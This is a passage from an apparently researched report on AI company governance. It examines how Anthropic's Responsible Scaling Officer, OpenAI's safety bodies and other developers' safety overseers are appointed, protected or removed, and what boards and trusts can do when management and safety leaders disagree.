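As a co-founder, Kaplan would be much harder to dismiss than an ordinary employee. According to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares*, he holds about 242.4 million Anthropic shares, slightly more than Dario Amodei's 240.6 million. After the share sale, he and the other six co-founders were to control just over half the votes on most stockholder matters through a jointly owned company. He doesn't need his salary, and a public break with him would alarm staff and investors.

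These advantages protect Kaplan's place at Anthropic better than they protect his role as RSO. The chief executive could ask him to give up the title and concentrate on research as chief science officer, and outsiders would have no particular reason to see this as a dismissal. Kaplan could resist, and his standing as a founder would make him difficult to overrule, but the RSP gives the RSO no right to stay.

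The same facts make him less independent. His fortune depends on Anthropic's value, so delaying an important model could cost him a lot of money. As chief science officer, he is part of management and presumably shares responsibility for the research whose risks he judges. He has also worked closely with the chief executive since at least 2021, when they left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

Anthropic guards against such conflicts when it chooses outside reviewers for its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors must also not have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. The RSP sets no such conditions for the RSO. It could hardly apply them in full to an employee who is paid partly in shares, but a founder holds far more shares than an ordinary employee.

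The February 2026 rewrite of the policy is the clearest public example of Kaplan's position on a contested safety decision. Version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Kaplan defended the change to *Time* magazine, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

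A critic could take Kaplan's public support for the rewrite as a sign that the person meant to restrain the company shared its commercial outlook. But he may have supported it on the merits, and Anthropic has a serious argument that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front. He may also have objected to parts of the rewrite in private. His public support doesn't show which of these is true, or whether he felt able to disagree.

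Having a co-founder as RSO therefore makes the chief executive less likely to remove an RSO who dissents, but it also makes the RSO less likely to dissent. The second effect is probably more important at Anthropic, because a chief executive has little reason to remove an RSO who shares the same history and financial interests. An outsider with no stake in the company might object more often, but the RSP alone would give them little protection against removal.

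If Kaplan did decide that a model was too dangerous, though, he would be unusually well placed to keep refusing, as any of Anthropic's other founders would be in the post. An ordinary employee serving as RSO would have the same six duties and the same share in approving Risk Reports, but could lose the title far more easily.

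## What can boards, Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation do if a safety officer is dismissed?

The board of Anthropic or OpenAI could order the chief executive to reinstate a dismissed safety officer, and could replace a chief executive who refused. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and the OpenAI Foundation can help the officer mainly by changing who sits on the board, or by threatening to. The Foundation also has a committee that can hold back a model, so it could act on the officer's warning even if the officer never returns.

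### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's structure changed when it sold shares to the public. It filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. The US securities regulator declared the statement effective on 18 November, according to the company's pricing announcement (Anthropic, 2026), and Anthropic completed the sale two days later (Anthropic, 2026). The arrangements Anthropic described to investors should therefore now be in force.

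Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds the only Class T share, which has no economic rights but elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The LTBT can also generally remove those four directors. It does not vote on matters that Anthropic puts to stockholders as a whole.

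The seven co-founders have the majority on those matters through Founder LLC, whose members they are. It holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes, including in elections for the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Anthropic cannot dilute the share's vote by issuing more stock, because the vote adjusts to stay at 50.1%, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which cites the final prospectus.

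The table shows how the seats divide. It combines a plan for the new board, reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, with a list of directors from early October in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post by loops (2026).

| Seats | Who elects the directors | Known directors in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Four | The LTBT, through the Class T share | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan; one seat vacant in early October |
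| Three | Founder LLC and the Class A stockholders, with the founders holding the majority | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei; the third not yet named in September |

The founders' share was a late addition to the filing. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts and finds no founder share in the first, which already gave the trust the right to elect a majority of the board. The change took no seats from the trust, but it gave the founders secure control of the other three.

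### How the founders vote

Each of the seven founders in Founder LLC has one vote, and a majority normally decides how the company votes its Class F share, although some decisions need more. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore normally needs the votes of three other founders. If no majority forms, the Class F votes are generally split in the same proportions as those of the Class A stockholders, who include the public.

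Four founders who thought Dario Amodei had wrongly dismissed the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) could probably vote him and his sister Daniela off Anthropic's board. He would still be chief executive until the directors replaced him.

Both known holders of the RSO post, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, are founders, so each has one of the seven votes. A founder who lost the RSO title could use that vote to oppose the chief executive, but might lose it by resigning in protest. The Straits Times, relaying a Reuters report on a draft of the filing, lists quitting, selling too many shares and removal for "cause" among the reasons a founder could be removed from Founder LLC. A founder who lost the title would therefore do better to stay at Anthropic and argue. An RSO who was not a founder would have no vote in Founder LLC, and the Class E shares that Anthropic created for its other employees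 carry votes only on limited matters.

The founders' control can end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day transition then generally begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The trust would keep its four seats, and ordinary stockholders would elect the other directors.

Anthropic's board would split into three groups serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report that KSL carried. If Delaware's default rule on staggered terms applied to the directors the trust appoints, the trust would need cause to remove them before their terms ended. Anthropic's charter may well exempt them, since the trust's power to remove them is central to the design.

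### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's trustees elect their own successors and serve one-year terms. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. The other trustees have included Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. In October, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported the newest appointment. Anthropic intends the trust to have five members.

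An Anthropic trustee with a one-year term faces the same kind of pressure as a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but from different people. Fellow trustees decide whether to renew the term, so a trustee who pressed for action over a dismissed Responsible Scaling Officer would need to keep the other trustees' confidence but not the chief executive's.

It is less clear who can remove a trustee during a term. The answer should be in the trust agreement, but loops noted that it was not public in early October. A separate voting agreement that might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways was not public either. loops thought Anthropic might publish both documents as part of the share offering.

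### The safety and risk committee

The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, although loops inferred this for Liddell because Anthropic did not specify in its announcement who had chosen him. Neither works for Anthropic's management, so a dismissed RSO would have good reason to approach them.

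It is unclear whether the committee's charter gives it a say over the RSO. KSL's report names the committee's members but does not describe their powers, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the committee no role in choosing or replacing the RSO.

A Delaware board can delegate most of its powers to a committee, so the directors could require this committee's consent before anyone replaced the RSO. If both members had to agree to a removal, either could block it. Without such a rule, the chief executive can probably remove the officer first, and the RSO then needs a majority of the whole board to undo the decision.

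The compensation and nominating committees could also matter, though less. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that only independent directors sit on the audit and compensation committees. Compensation committees usually set senior executives' pay, so if the RSO is a senior executive, management may not have the final decision on the RSO's pay. The nominating committee, which helps choose directors, is not fully independent because it includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq normally requires listed companies to have independent directors in that role, but Anthropic qualifies for an exemption.

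### Counting the votes

Suppose Anthropic's RSO refuses to approve a Risk Report, the chief executive gives the title to a more willing colleague, and a director proposes that the board order the first RSO's reinstatement. Under Delaware's default rules, at least four of the seven directors must attend, and a majority of those present decides. The same rules apply to replacing the chief executive. Anthropic's charter or bylaws could set a higher threshold for either decision.

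The table assumes that Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan all support the RSO.

| Directors present | Votes needed | Can those three decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 4 | No, they need one more |
| Six, because the trust's fourth seat is vacant | 4 | No, they need one more |
| Six, because Dario Amodei stays away | 4 | No, they need one more |
| Five, because the fourth seat is vacant and Dario Amodei stays away | 3 | Yes |
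| Five, because both Amodeis stay away | 3 | Yes |

The chief executive might well step aside from a vote on his own job. On a full board of seven, the threshold would still be four votes, because a majority of six is also four. If he attended and abstained, he would still count as present.

An empty board seat hurts the dismissed RSO. If the other three directors supported the chief executive, the vote would tie three to three, so the proposal would fail and the new RSO would stay. Before the share sale, Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. It is uncertain whether the new charter keeps that rule. The rule would help him most with his own proposals, such as one asking the board to endorse the new RSO.

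The trust's fourth director could therefore decide the outcome, and accounts differ on how freely the trust can choose that person. The Tech Portal and The Straits Times simply count four seats for the trust. On the cover of its filing, Anthropic wrote that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the directors who make up the majority. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz calls one of those seats "trickier" than the others. According to some press accounts, the trust nominates a candidate for one seat but needs the nominating committee's consent. That would fit both "generally" and Mowshowitz's remark, but it is unconfirmed.

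If the trust can choose freely, it can fill the seat with someone sympathetic to the RSO, and its four directors can then outvote the rest of the board. If it needs the committee's consent, the company's president helps approve the director with the deciding vote. She might not be able to block a candidate alone, depending on the committee's other members and voting rules, but the trust would still have a reason to avoid anyone likely to provoke a dispute.

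The consent rule would matter again if the fourth director sided with the chief executive. The trust could remove that director, turning a four-to-three defeat into a three-to-three tie, but it would then need the committee's consent to appoint a replacement who could break the tie in the RSO's favour.

Replacing the chief executive takes the same number of votes as reinstating the RSO, but it is a far bigger step. A director might support the RSO and still think that removing a founder who runs a trillion-dollar company would do more harm than good. If the chief executive suspects this, he can ignore the board's instruction to reinstate the RSO. And if the board does replace him, his successor may prefer to choose a new RSO.

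### What the trust can do by itself

NDTV Profit points out that the trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive under the powers described in the prospectus. Anthropic had already stated in 2023 that the trust could not remove any employee. This limit protects an RSO from dismissal by trustees who dislike the officer's judgements, but it also leaves the trustees with no direct power over a chief executive who dismisses the officer.

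The trustees can still put pressure on the directors by asking for an explanation, advising the board to reverse the decision, or warning the directors the trust had elected that they might lose their seats. The trust would lose little by giving such a warning, and it might sway an undecided director.

Carrying out the warning would be harder. The trust can probably remove its directors quickly once the trustees agree, because it holds all the stock that elects them. It would then have to find replacements willing to join the board during a dispute, and it could not be sure how they would vote.

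The trust would also have to know about a dismissal to respond to it. Under the charter that loops examined in October, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but loops mentions no such notice for replacing the RSO. Requiring Anthropic to notify the trustees a few weeks before a removal would be a small burden and would let them object while the officer was still in the post.

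### OpenAI's chain of control

The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them. Those directors oversee the chief executive, who appoints the members of the SAG. On paper, the Foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust because it fills all the board seats. According to Fortune (2026), the Foundation kept its control through the company's restructuring in October 2025.

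The Foundation's power to replace the operating company's directors is a weak check because the two boards have largely consisted of the same people. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. If the company's directors ignored a SAG member's dismissal, the Foundation could replace them only if most of its own directors voted to remove themselves from the company's board. They are unlikely to judge the dismissal differently when they meet as the Foundation.

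The main exception was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). He sat only on the Foundation's board.

The SSC was much closer to management when OpenAI's board created it in May 2024. Its first members were Altman, the chief executive, and three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. If a SAG member had complained to the committee about Altman, the complaint would have gone to a body that included him. Altman and Taylor left in September 2024, and Kolter became chair. The other members were then D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency.

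### The undertakings to the attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed OpenAI's restructuring because a nonprofit controlled the company. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for several commitments from OpenAI.

Under one of these, the SSC can require additional safeguards and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Another keeps Kolter off the operating company's board but lets him attend its meetings and see the information its directors see. The company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' interests, when they decide on safety and security.

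None of these undertakings by OpenAI expressly gives its Safety and Security Committee power over personnel. The committee oversees safety practices and models, but it does not choose the members of the Safety Advisory Group or approve their removal. Dismissing a critic from the group would not by itself break the undertakings.

The SSC could still help by using its power over releases. If the SAG's only biologist lost their seat after objecting to a model, the committee could conclude that the group's review was no longer reliable and hold the model back until someone with the same expertise had repeated the review. It could also make the biologist's return a condition of release, although that would indirectly decide a personnel question, and OpenAI might contest it. Either way, the dismissal would delay the release, which the chief executive had presumably hoped to avoid.

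Anthropic's trust has no general power of this kind. It would have to work through the directors, except on the Risk Reports that need its approval.

It is hard to judge how willing the SSC is to use its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but declined to say whether it had ever done so. If a committee never halts a release, that could be because it is timid or because management fixes problems before it has to act.

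### Would the directors find out in time?

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's safety policy expressly requires the chief executive to tell the board about replacing a safety officer who dissents, so the directors may have to learn of it from the officer, a colleague or the press.

Anthropic's stock market listing does little to ensure that an RSO's dismissal becomes public. US securities rules require a listed company to report the departure of its chief executive, its finance chief and a few other top executives within four business days. The RSO is not one of these executives, so Anthropic would have to report the change only if the RSO also held one of those positions and left it. If an RSO lost the title but kept another job at the company, the change would probably not appear in any filing.

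The rules on directors are more useful. If a director resigns because of a disagreement with management over the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must publicly describe the disagreement and file any letter the director has written about it. A director elected by the trust could therefore make a hidden dismissal public by resigning over it. But the RSO would then lose that director's vote, which could be decisive if the other directors were evenly divided.

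The chief executive can act faster than the directors. He can name a new Responsible Scaling Officer in an afternoon, and that person can approve the disputed report the next day. Calling a board meeting, hearing both sides and deciding whether the dismissal was fair could easily take weeks. The directors would do better to suspend the release first and look into the dismissal afterwards. At Anthropic, even a suspension would take a majority of the directors present, while OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can order one without the rest of the board.

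### What directors owe the company

The trust cannot simply tell its four directors how to vote, because all directors owe their duties to the company, whoever elected them. Since Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A director could weigh these honestly and still conclude that the chief executive was right to replace an RSO who had misread the evidence.

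The directors would probably hear the chief executive's account of the dismissal first. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them, so directors have no strong legal reason to look further unless something seems wrong. A written objection from the Responsible Scaling Officer would make it harder for them to accept the chief executive's account.

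Directors also have a duty to monitor serious risks. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a stockholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The stockholder alleged that the directors had no system to keep themselves informed about food safety, the most important risk in their business. Severe risks from models are at least as central to Anthropic and OpenAI as food safety was to Blue Bell. If directors knew that the chief executive had removed a safety officer over a warning and did nothing, they could face a similar claim.

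The prospect of a stockholder lawsuit should make directors more attentive, but it is a weak protection for the officer. These lawsuits succeed only if the directors acted in bad faith, and stockholders usually bring them after the harm has happened. Even if a court found the directors at fault, it would not give the officer the job back.

The law may help an RSO more by giving them a reason to go to the board. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that corporate officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting warning signs to their superiors or the board. An RSO who is legally a corporate officer could cite that duty when approaching the directors and would look less disloyal. The ruling does not clearly cover an RSO who is an officer only in title.

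### Is the trust weak in practice?

Long before the share sale, the LessWrong essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders might be able to overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published enough for outsiders to tell. If stockholders can do this, a trust that sided with an RSO against management might win the board vote and then lose its powers.

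Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It defended this by saying that the trust was an experiment with an untried design, so it wanted a way to correct mistakes. It planned to raise the required majorities as the trust gained power. This is a reasonable way to treat an untested institution, but stockholders could also use their power when the trust was working as intended and they disliked the result.

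Anthropic answered part of the criticism when it told investors in its share sale filing, a document with legal consequences, that the trust elects most of the board. But Mowshowitz concludes from the same filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The employees vote through their Class E shares, and he notes that an employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares that person has pledged to charity.

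Anthropic's staff could decide whether the trust prevails in a dispute over an RSO. Many of them joined because of the company's concern with safety and might side with the officer, but they might instead side with the founders, whom they know much better than the trustees. OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in November 2023, when the board dismissed him and he returned four days later. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, attributes the reversal to an employee revolt and pressure from investors. A commenter on the LessWrong essay similarly suggests that Anthropic's board has less real power than its leaders and staff.

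OpenAI's experience may also make directors elsewhere more cautious. Fortune quotes a researcher who wrote a paper on such corporate "guardians". He argues that the attempt to remove Altman made OpenAI less safe, because Altman stayed while the directors and leading researchers who cared most about safety left. He may be giving too much weight to one case. The directors explained their decision badly, and a board with a documented complaint from a safety officer might keep more support. Still, directors who accept his argument will hesitate to risk their seats for one employee, especially if they expect to lose.

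The trust's directors may also find it hard to judge who is right. Hastings co-founded Netflix, and the other two come from the drug industry and government. They have plenty of experience with difficult executives but are less equipped to decide whether a model behaved well only because it could tell it was being tested. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Such directors might act faster if the chief executive had hidden a report from them than if he and the RSO had interpreted the same report differently.

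The trust can also take months to appoint a director. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had still not filled his seat in early October. It may have been waiting for the share sale, or searching carefully for someone without a conflict of interest. Meanwhile, it had only three of the four directors it was entitled to, so reversing an RSO's dismissal would have required a vote from a director the trust had not elected.

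## What do other developers' policies say about appointment and removal?

Of eight major developers, only OpenAI states in its policy who appoints its safety overseers. None of the eight is known to have published a rule on removing them. The six developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic mostly specify even less. Some name a post without explaining who fills it, while others name only the executives who decide on a release, or nobody.

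Four of the six policies date from 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is from February, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from April and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) from June. Meta released version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April, with the announcement *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* is undated. G42 launched its framework in February 2025, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025).

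California's SB 53, which requires such policies, influenced some of these texts. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which preceded its current policy, stated that the company complied with the law. Microsoft revised its policy partly because of the law, but the changes it lists concern risks, scope and the timing of assessments, not who holds a safety post.

| Developer and version | Post or body named | Who appoints | Term and removal | Who makes the final decision | Board's stated part |
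|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | "OpenAI Leadership" | One year, renewable; no removal rule | OpenAI Leadership | May reverse decisions |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) | Not stated | Not stated | Chief executive and RSO, for Risk Reports | Approves policy changes and some Risk Reports |
| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | Director of Alignment and Risk | Not stated; the Chief AI Officer "supervises" the Director | Not stated | Chief AI Officer | "oversight of the company's product and regulatory compliance" |
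| G42, February 2025 | "Frontier AI Governance Board" | No rule known | No rule known | Unclear | Unclear |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Chief Responsible AI Officer, for policy updates only | Not stated | Not stated | "Executive Officers (or their delegates)" | "board oversight", without details |
| Amazon, undated | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | "senior leadership" | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | "the appropriate governance function" | Unspecified "corporate governance bodies" review updates |
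| xAI, June 2026 | "risk owners", not identified | No rule known | No rule known | Unclear | Unclear |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also lists policies from NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. These four companies are not in the table, but they may still have rules on appointment or removal.

The eight policies fall into four groups:

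- **Who appoints is stated:** OpenAI
- **A post or body is named, but not who appoints to it:** Anthropic, Meta and G42
- **Only a decision-maker is named:** Microsoft and Amazon
- **No one is named:** Google DeepMind and xAI

Microsoft is a borderline case because its Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the policy before Microsoft adopts them, but has no stated role in decisions about particular models.

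### Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk

Meta's arrangement is the closest to Anthropic's. The Director of Alignment and Risk assesses risks, prepares the reports that Meta publishes with its models, and updates the framework. The Chief AI Officer supervises the Director and oversees the whole process. Meta's rules on accountability do not specify who can appoint or dismiss either of them. As the Director's supervisor, the Chief AI Officer can probably replace the Director, perhaps with the chief executive's agreement.

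The Director has the most influence before Meta adds safeguards to a model, when the Chief AI Officer "and" the Director assign it a risk level. If they rate it high or critical, Meta can deploy it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. The word "and" suggests that both must agree, so a Director who considered a model dangerous could refuse to rate it as moderate.

The Director's position is weaker once the safeguards are in place. The Chief AI Officer "or" the Director then decides whether to approve the model, ask for more tests or require better safeguards. Another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. These rules seem to let the Chief AI Officer release a model over the Director's objection, but not the other way round. Anthropic's RSO is in a stronger position, because the RSO probably has to approve a Risk Report alongside the chief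 executive.

In a serious dispute, the Director would therefore usually be opposing their own supervisor. Meta's one helpful promise is that the Chief AI Officer must ensure the Director has enough staff, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" risk work. The Chief AI Officer would break that promise by cutting the Director's team in response to an unwelcome assessment, but not by replacing the Director with someone more agreeable.

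Meta is also developing a procedure for reporting breaches of the framework and promises to protect employees who use it in good faith. All reports will ultimately go to the Chief AI Officer, the Director and Meta's internal governance team. A complaint that the Chief AI Officer had bypassed the Director would therefore go to the Chief AI Officer, although the governance team could still investigate.

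### Microsoft and Amazon leave the decision to executives

Microsoft staff who recommend deploying a model must argue to the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives make the final decision and also judge whether the staff made a good-faith attempt to assess the model.

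Microsoft does not identify those staff. An employee who refused to recommend deployment would have no protected position, and a manager could presumably ask a colleague to write the recommendation instead. Microsoft does require the internal experts who decide whether to bring in outside evaluators to be independent of the team that developed the model, but both can still answer to the same senior executives.

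Microsoft's policy is subject to internal audit and board oversight, and employees can raise concerns anonymously. Microsoft quotes on its website what appears to be a board committee's remit, which covers responsible AI along with environmental sustainability, privacy, antitrust, trade and national security. Directors who oversee this much are unlikely to notice that one safety employee has changed jobs unless someone tells them.

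Amazon's policy, which it applies to its Nova models, requires evaluators to report to senior leadership when a model exceeds one of its danger thresholds. The report goes to the senior vice president for the team that developed the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and makes a "go/no-go decision". The policy does not define senior leadership, so it could include that senior vice president, who may be keen to release the model. The chief security officer seems the recipient most likely to object, but has no separate right of approval.

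At Amazon, as at OpenAI, the executives who decide on a release cannot blame an adviser if it goes wrong. But if Amazon's board wanted to protect dissent, it would have to create a post with a role in the decision before it could add a rule on removal.

### A seat that goes with an executive job

G42 has a Frontier AI Governance Board that oversees safety protocols, compliance and incident response. It appears to be a committee of executives, separate from the company's board of directors. In its announcement, G42 named Andrew Jackson, its chief responsible AI officer, as one of the governance board's leaders. Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, also listed Alexander Trafton, the head of technology risk.

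G42's announcement introduced both men by their jobs, which may simply have been a description but probably means that their seats go with those jobs. If so, whoever appoints the chief responsible AI officer, probably the chief executive, also chooses a leader of the safety board.

A seat on G42's safety board is harder to take away quietly than one on OpenAI's SAG, where the chief executive can decline to renew a member's appointment. To remove a dissenter, G42's chief executive would have to move an executive out of a senior job, find a successor and explain the change to colleagues.

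A G42 executive who objects to a release also risks losing their whole job, whereas a SAG member may lose only their seat. An executive with a large salary and a department to run might therefore be more cautious than a SAG member, even though the executive's seat looks more secure.

A reorganisation could change the safety board without anyone dismissing a member. If G42 merged technology risk into a larger department, Trafton's seat might disappear or pass to the head of that department. A rule that gave the seat to a named person for a fixed period would prevent this, but it could leave the board with a member who no longer had access to the relevant staff or information.

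Jackson was also the chief executive of Inception, G42's AI unit, according to Intelligent CIO Middle East. If one of Inception's models came before the safety board, he would be judging a product of the business he ran. G42 said that its framework included "independent governance mechanisms", but executives who sit on the board because of their jobs are not independent of management, so the phrase may refer to something else, such as outside audits.

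### A safety body inside a larger company

Google DeepMind belongs to Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded. Google DeepMind's safety policy does not name an officer, committee or council. If a model reaches one of the policy's danger thresholds, Google DeepMind can generally release it outside the company only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the remaining risk.

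In the post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's team criticises the framework for not specifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. They also note that Google DeepMind does not appear to have a separate policy for complying with Californian and European law, so the missing rules are probably not in another public framework.

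However, Google has described several safety bodies elsewhere. According to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. This forum may well be the "governance function" in the policy.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes two further councils. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair one that evaluates projects against Google's AI principles. The other works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, leads it. All three hold senior jobs at Google DeepMind, so their council roles may also come with those jobs.

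Google's management and Alphabet's board have authority over all of these bodies. Some of their members also sit together on an AGI Futures Council, which Google says complements the forums that review launches. It is unclear who chooses the council's members or whether it can stop a release.

Suppose a member of the Launch Review forum objects to a model, and Google DeepMind's chief executive gives her seat to someone else. Google's chief executive could reverse the decision, and Alphabet's directors could order him to. But he could also have demanded her removal himself, even if all of Google DeepMind's leaders supported her. She has more superiors who could help her than a safety officer at an independent developer does, but also more who could have her replaced.

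The AGI Futures Council could bring the safety officer's concerns to Alphabet's directors before a dispute became a crisis. But the directors would probably hear those concerns from the managers she disagreed with, or with those managers present. Directors who had already discussed a model at the council might also find it awkward to conclude later that Google should not have released it.

Alphabet's directors oversee many other businesses, including search, advertising and cloud computing, so they are less likely than Anthropic's directors to notice a change in the safety staff. But Alphabet also depends less on any one model, so a delay would harm it less. If the directors supported management, the dissenter would have no outside trust or foundation to turn to, because stockholders elect Alphabet's board.

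xAI's policy is similarly vague. The company designates "risk owners" to reduce the risks it has identified and to watch for serious incidents, but does not identify them. It promises to go ahead with a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", wording that leaves out who makes the determination.

### What a missing rule does and does not show

A company may have a rule that its published policy omits. Google DeepMind's safety policy, for example, does not specify which body approves its releases, but Google has described one in another document. Any of these developers could have an internal charter, a board resolution or an employment contract that protects a safety officer.

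Company law fills some of the gaps, but it varies by jurisdiction. Delaware's defaults apply only to Delaware companies. Microsoft is a Washington State corporation, and G42 is based in Abu Dhabi. xAI's policy gives the company's name as xAI LLC. A limited liability company doesn't need a board of directors, because its owners can agree on another way to run it. An xAI risk owner who lost the role might have no board to appeal to.

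Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are listed companies and must file their bylaws publicly, so outsiders can check how they choose their corporate officers. But bylaws usually cover only the most senior positions and are unlikely to mention a post like Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk.

When a policy omits a rule on removal, the company has made no public promise on that point in the policy. If Meta replaced its Director for objecting to a model, critics could call the decision unwise, but they could not point to a removal rule that Meta had broken. California's fines for violating a policy also give developers a reason to leave out rules on personnel, since they might break any promise they add. The omission may therefore reflect legal caution more than a wish to make dissenters easy to remove.

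A clear rule can also leave an overseer unprotected, as OpenAI's rule on appointing the SAG does. A safety officer at a company with a vague policy could be more secure if the board had privately reserved the right to approve their removal. But the officer could rely on that protection only if they knew about it, and outsiders could not tell whether the company had respected it.

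## What happened when safety leaders and management disagreed?

No AI developer is publicly known to have removed someone from a post named in its frontier safety policy for opposing a model's release. The known disputes involve either a chief executive or safety staff who had no role in such a policy. In other cases a safety leader lost a post, but nobody has described a disagreement. The cases still give some evidence of how management uses its power over safety staff and who helps dissenters.

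| Person and job | Post in a frontier safety policy? | Who could remove them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, November 2023 | No; OpenAI published its policy a month later | The nonprofit's board | The board dismissed him, and he returned within days |
| Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, heads of OpenAI's Superalignment team, May 2024 | No | Management | Both resigned |
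| Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, July 2024 | The policy gave duties to his team, not to its head | Management | Management moved him to a research job |
| Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, July 2026 | Yes, with a right to propose policy changes | Probably management | He left after a reorganisation |
| Dylan Scandinaro, OpenAI's head of preparedness, July 2026 | Yes, with a right to propose policy changes | Probably management | He moved to a research job |
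| Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, heads of Google's Ethical AI team, 2020 and 2021 | No | Management | Google dismissed Mitchell; it says Gebru resigned, and she says it dismissed her |
| Ryan Beiermeister, an OpenAI vice president, early 2026 | No | Management | OpenAI dismissed her |
| Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, OpenAI safety researchers, autumn 2026 | None known | Management | OpenAI dismissed them |
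| Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, September 2026 | Yes, with a right to propose policy changes | Probably management | OpenAI shelved a model that Jain said fell short |

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Nobody seriously disputed its power to do so. Four of the six directors had agreed on the decision: Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

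Within three days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and only D'Angelo kept his.

Accounts differ on how far this was a disagreement about safety. Fortune (2024) describes the board as focused on safety, and says Altman had earlier berated Toner for co-writing a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised OpenAI. Toner later alleged that he had tried to push her off the board because of the paper, and that he had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust,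 not concern about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. The two accounts overlap, because it is a safety problem if directors cannot trust what they are told about safety, even when they have no concerns about a particular model.

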